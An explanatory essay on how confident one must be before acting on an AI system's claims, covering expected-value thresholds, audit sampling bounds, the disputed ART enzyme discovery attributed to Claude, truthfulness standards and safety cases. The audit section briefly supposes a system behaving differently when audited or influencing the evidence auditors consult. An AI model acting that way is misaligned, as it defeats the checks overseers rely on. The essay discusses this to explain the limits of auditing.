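A garage visit costs $100. If the system is right, Sally saves that money by staying away. If it is wrong, ignoring the rattle will cost her $1,900 more than an early repair would have. Let c be her credence that the system is right, G the gain from acting on a true claim, and L the loss from acting on a false one. Compared with going to the garage, the average result of trusting the system is:

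c × G − (1 − c) × L

This is positive when:

c > L / (G + L)

Here L is nineteen times G, so Sally should trust the system only if her credence is above 1,900/2,000, or 95%. On average, she would gain $40 at 97% and lose $100 at 90%.

How confident someone needs to be in a claim before acting on it depends on what is at stake, and the threshold can be very low. If a smoke alarm goes off at work, walking outside takes Sally ten minutes and staying in a burning building could kill her, so she should leave even if she thinks there is only a 1% chance of a fire. The threshold reaches 100% only if there is nothing to gain from acting or the loss from acting on a false claim is infinite.

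Sally does not have to refute the sceptic first either. If she is a brain in a vat and there is no car, garage or money, both options are equally good, so that possibility does not affect her choice. If a computer simulates repair bills, and they matter to her as much as real ones would, she faces the original calculation. The threshold is 95% in either case.

The formula also shows what a check is worth. Suppose Sally's credence is 90%, so she plans to go to the garage. A neighbour who knows about cars offers to look first, and he wrongly accepts 10% of false diagnoses and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If he agrees with the system, her credence rises to about 99% and she can stay at home. On average, his help is worth:

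0.9 × 0.95 × $100 − 0.1 × 0.1 × $1,900 = $66.50

If she would go to the garage whatever he said, his help would be worth nothing.

### When a loss can't be undone

A credence above the threshold isn't always enough reason to act, because Sally may also be able to wait. Suppose her credence is 97%, and a free inspection tomorrow will settle the matter for practical purposes. Waiting costs her $5 in bus fares.

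| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Trust the system now, if a mistake costs $1,900 | $97 − $57 = $40 |
| Trust the system now, if she can undo a mistake for $50 | $97 − $1.50 = $95.50 |
| Wait for the inspection | $97 − $5 = $92 |

She should wait if the damage would be permanent, even though her credence is above 95%, and act now if she could easily undo it. Risking an irreversible loss therefore requires more confidence, because such losses are usually larger and acting too early gives up the chance to use better evidence. Later gains also can't make up for a fatal loss. A person who takes a 1% risk of death a hundred times has only about a 37% chance of surviving.

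For the worst losses, no available check may be good enough. If the loss from acting on a false claim is a million times the gain from acting on a true one, acting is worthwhile only when confidence in the claim exceeds about 99.9999%. In Ord and colleagues' example of a possible disaster, nobody could be more confident than that, because the argument for safety might be flawed. Reducing the possible loss is then often easier than becoming more confident. For instance, a company can install an AI system's code on one computer with a backup before putting it on every machine.

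### What a clean audit shows

A company that relies on thousands of claims from an AI system can't check them all, but it can check a random sample. Suppose an auditor checks 300 and finds no errors. If a share p of the system's claims are false and the auditor catches every error, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1%, this is about 4.9%. A system with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore pass such an audit less than 5% of the time, and statisticians say that the rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. The company's credence that the rate is below 1% should also depend on what it had reason to believe before the audit, so it needn't be 0.95.

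If the auditor catches only half of the errors, each claim produces a detected error with probability p/2, and the bound doubles:

| Share of errors the auditor catches | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| All | About 1% |
| Half | About 2% |
| One tenth | About 10% |

Planting known errors among the claims gives a rough estimate of the auditor's catch rate.

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on hard claims. Suppose a system makes 10,000 claims, of which 9,900 are routine and all true, while the other 100 are hard and half of them are false. The overall error rate is 0.5%. A random audit of 300 claims will include about three hard ones, and there is a 22% chance that it finds no errors. Auditors would learn more by sampling the hard claims separately.

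A random sample supports conclusions only about the pool it came from. If all 300 audited claims concerned contract law and the company now asks the system about enzymes, the audit provides no direct evidence about the new answers.

The figures also don't apply if the system behaves differently when it is being audited, because the sample then doesn't show how it usually behaves. Auditors can reduce this risk by letting the system work as usual and choosing claims at random afterwards, so that it can't take extra care over the ones they will check. But if the system has learned which errors auditors miss, or influences the evidence they consult, the catch rate could be close to zero. The upper bound would then be so high that the company would learn almost nothing from a clean audit.

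### One announcement, several claims

An audit needs many similar claims, but a scientific discovery is usually a single claim with several parts, each of which may need a different check.

Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that Claude had found the system "autonomously". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. To evaluate the announcement, we need to ask whether the system works, whether it is new, and how much of the discovery was Claude's.

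Anthropic's team asked Claude to look for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how AI agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports. One agent noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA beside an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. The system, which Anthropic named ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and a row of 3 to 21 DNA repeats.

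There is good evidence that the repeats produce short RNA molecules. Anthropic's team found these molecules in data from a 2022 experiment, where they made up to 8% of the virus's RNA shortly after infection. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the original researchers had not been studying ART, so they had no reason to favour this result. Anthropic's team then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found short RNAs again.

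But the team had not shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs, or that the system can edit genes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding "preliminary" but said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. If investors sold because of the announcement, they were acting on the possibility of gene editing, the part of the claim with the least evidence.

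**Is it new?** The Indian Express's *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic claimed Claude was the first to recognise the wider system, including the repeats and the partner protein. Anthropic did not claim to have discovered the enzyme itself, which earlier studies had identified.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. In a New York Times article that also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his group had studied the same systems for four years without publishing. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. He says his group identified the associated RNAs and protein more than a year before the announcement. Seth Shipman,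 a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and others in the field had discussed the systems with Mestre for years.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier *published* description of the ART system. Both accounts could be true, because even a thorough literature search can't find an unpublished manuscript, and some specialists may have known of the system before any journal described it.

**Was it Claude's discovery?** Mestre had used Claude for much of his research and shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on these enzymes. He was struck that Anthropic's agents had picked out the same 2022 data his group had analysed. He suggested that either his material had reached the model through training, or Anthropic's scientists had known more and guided the search more than they had disclosed. He told CNN that he found the second explanation more plausible, and that he could not show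 that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work.

Anthropic denied that it had trained Claude on any user transcripts, and said that its biology team had no access to them. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in their preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that transcripts of the search show Claude noticing the repeats while it examined the DNA. This is good evidence that the agent spotted the pattern during the search, but weaker evidence about what the model had learned beforehand or why the team chose this search. According to the Irish Times, the scientists gave Claude five example enzymes and did not publish their exact prompts.

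The shared dataset is some evidence for Mestre's suspicion, but its strength depends on how many suitable datasets exist. If there were only a few, an agent that had never seen his work might well have chosen the same one. Mestre said that coincidences happen and that people in the field do similar things. A better test would be to give the same instructions to a model trained before he shared his drafts. If that model also found ART, his drafts would not be needed to explain the result. If it didn't, it might just be a weaker model.

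| Part of the claim | Useful check | Evidence by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats produce short RNAs | Infection data and a test in *E. coli* | Both support it |
| The enzyme uses those RNAs, or can edit genes | Laboratory tests of the enzyme | None yet |
| Nobody had published the full system | A search of papers and patents | Anthropic knew of no earlier publication |
| Nobody else had found it | Dated private records and other scientists' testimony | Mestre's account, with support from Shipman, counts against it |
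| Claude found it with little guidance | Prompts, search transcripts and training records | Disputed |

Different people need different rows of this table. A biologist deciding whether to spend a week testing the enzyme may need only modest confidence that it does something useful, while a company planning to build a therapy on it needs far more. Someone who wants to know how independently AI systems can do research needs the last row, and learning that the enzyme works wouldn't help them.

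Mestre is moving his projects away from Claude without waiting for the last row to be settled, although he says he can't prove that it used his work. This can be reasonable even if he thinks it fairly unlikely that Claude did, since switching to another model may do him little harm and losing credit for years of research would do him a lot.

### Who decides which AI statements are false?

Companies and users could rely on AI claims more easily if there were penalties for false ones. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues suggested penalising "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Unlike most laws against fraud and perjury, this standard doesn't depend on what the speaker knew or intended, which is hard to establish for an AI system. It also doesn't penalise every false statement,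 which would be too strict because no system can avoid all errors. Institutions would evaluate systems before and after release.

Suppose an AI system with access to the news had told a user in October 2026 that ART edits human genes. That would have been a negligent falsehood, because nobody had shown that its enzyme even works. Saying "ART might turn out to be useful for editing genes" would have been acceptable.

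The main objection is that somebody has to decide what is true, and they could be mistaken or serve a government's interests. Evans and colleagues themselves warn that political capture could turn such a standard into a tool for censorship and propaganda. Even honest experts can be wrong for a long time. Most American geologists rejected continental drift for decades, and a regulator in 1940 might have penalised an AI system for defending it.

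One reply is that the standard concerns the evidence available at the time and allows for uncertainty. A system in 1940 could have reported that a minority of geologists thought the continents had moved, and given the theory a 20% chance. Such a standard protects dissenting views only if the regulator is sensible, since an overconfident regulator might judge even a 20% estimate negligent.

A stronger reply is that someone already makes these decisions. The company that trains a system chooses which answers to reward, usually without publishing its reasons or offering an appeal. Courts and advertising regulators also rule on factual claims, but under rules the public can see. An institution that had to publish its reasons and hear appeals might be less dangerous than a few companies deciding in private. Having several evaluators would help, though less if they all relied on the same sources.

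An AI system could also avoid penalties by adding "possibly" to everything. Evaluators can discourage this by asking for a probability c and charging a penalty of (c − 1)² if the claim is true and c² if it is false. A system that always says 50% pays 0.25 per claim. One that says 90% about claims that are true 90% of the time pays on average:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

Scoring works well for weather forecasts, where everyone soon learns the answer. On hard questions, the evaluator's answer key may contain errors, as many benchmarks do, and a system could lose points for being right. Evaluators may also misjudge which falsehoods were avoidable. If they decide this by whether other AI systems recognise the error, they will count a mistake that every system makes as unavoidable.

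### Safety cases and outside evaluators

Some institutions ask for a safety case instead of a score. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and a regulator can then question each step.

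In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI, and described four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- The system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
- It might be capable, but safeguards would stop it.
- It could get past the safeguards, but it wouldn't try.
- AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

The first is the easiest to test, but it stops working once a system becomes capable enough. The third depends on what the system would do in untested situations, and the fourth on whether the advisers deserve trust. A safety case can't remove these difficulties, but it can show which assumption a release depends on.

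Outsiders can check such an argument only if they can see the evidence. In September 2026, Amodei proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match it. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September both companies and four others signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

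These commitments to allow checking aren't yet evidence that any particular system is safe. The value of embedded evaluators will depend on whether they can choose what to inspect, publish findings the company dislikes, and keep their posts afterwards. If they can see only what the company shows them, their approval adds little to the company's own.

Evaluators with full access could investigate things that outsiders can't. In the ART dispute, for example, an evaluator could compare Anthropic's training records with Mestre's drafts and read the instructions given to the agents. Neither side would have to publish confidential material, though the rest of us would have to trust the evaluator.

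### Can checking keep up?

The agents searched the database in less than a day, but more than two weeks after the announcement, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether ART's enzyme does anything. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that life sciences results are more complex and expensive to verify than mathematical ones.

Catalini and colleagues use an economic model to predict that this gap will widen. More computing power and accumulated knowledge make it cheaper to produce work, while the cost of verifying it depends on people's limited time and experience. They argue that the first popular AI products, such as chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code, produced output that people can check in seconds. They also worry about how future checkers will gain expertise, since people often become experts by doing the routine work that AI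 now does.

A company may also have too little reason to check. Suppose it gains $1 million from releasing a system that works and loses $1 million if the system fails, while a failure costs other people another $18 million. If the company counts only its own losses, it will release the system whenever it is more than 50% confident that the system works. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would need to be more than 95% confident. This is one argument for legal liability, which Catalini and colleagues recommend.

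Ding and colleagues provide some evidence of how much checking developers do. Only 38% of the 24 AI research systems they examined had a reported method for checking whether results were new, the question that caused trouble for ART. Of the nine most autonomous systems, only one had an externally validated check built into its research cycle, and it predated language-model agents. The sample is small, and the two people classifying the systems agreed less often about novelty and autonomy than about whether the code was public. Developers may also have run checks they didn't report.

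People don't always have to do more checking when a system makes more claims. A random sample of 300 claims gives almost the same bound on the error rate whether the system made 10,000 claims or 10 million. But a 1% error rate means 100 false claims in the first case and 100,000 in the second, and the sample doesn't show which of the unchecked claims are false. If a single false claim could do serious damage, people need to check each claim that would be dangerous if false.

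### Two opposite mistakes

No claim is certain, but some deserve more confidence than others. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Cigarette companies didn't have to show that smoking was safe if smokers treated any remaining uncertainty as a reason to keep smoking. Two separate sources of data support the claim that ART produces short RNAs, while nothing yet shows that it edits human genes. The possibility of laboratory error should make us slightly less confident in both claims, but it doesn't make them equally credible.

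A claim can still be wrong after it has passed a check. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the document was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for more than 30 years. He concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash.
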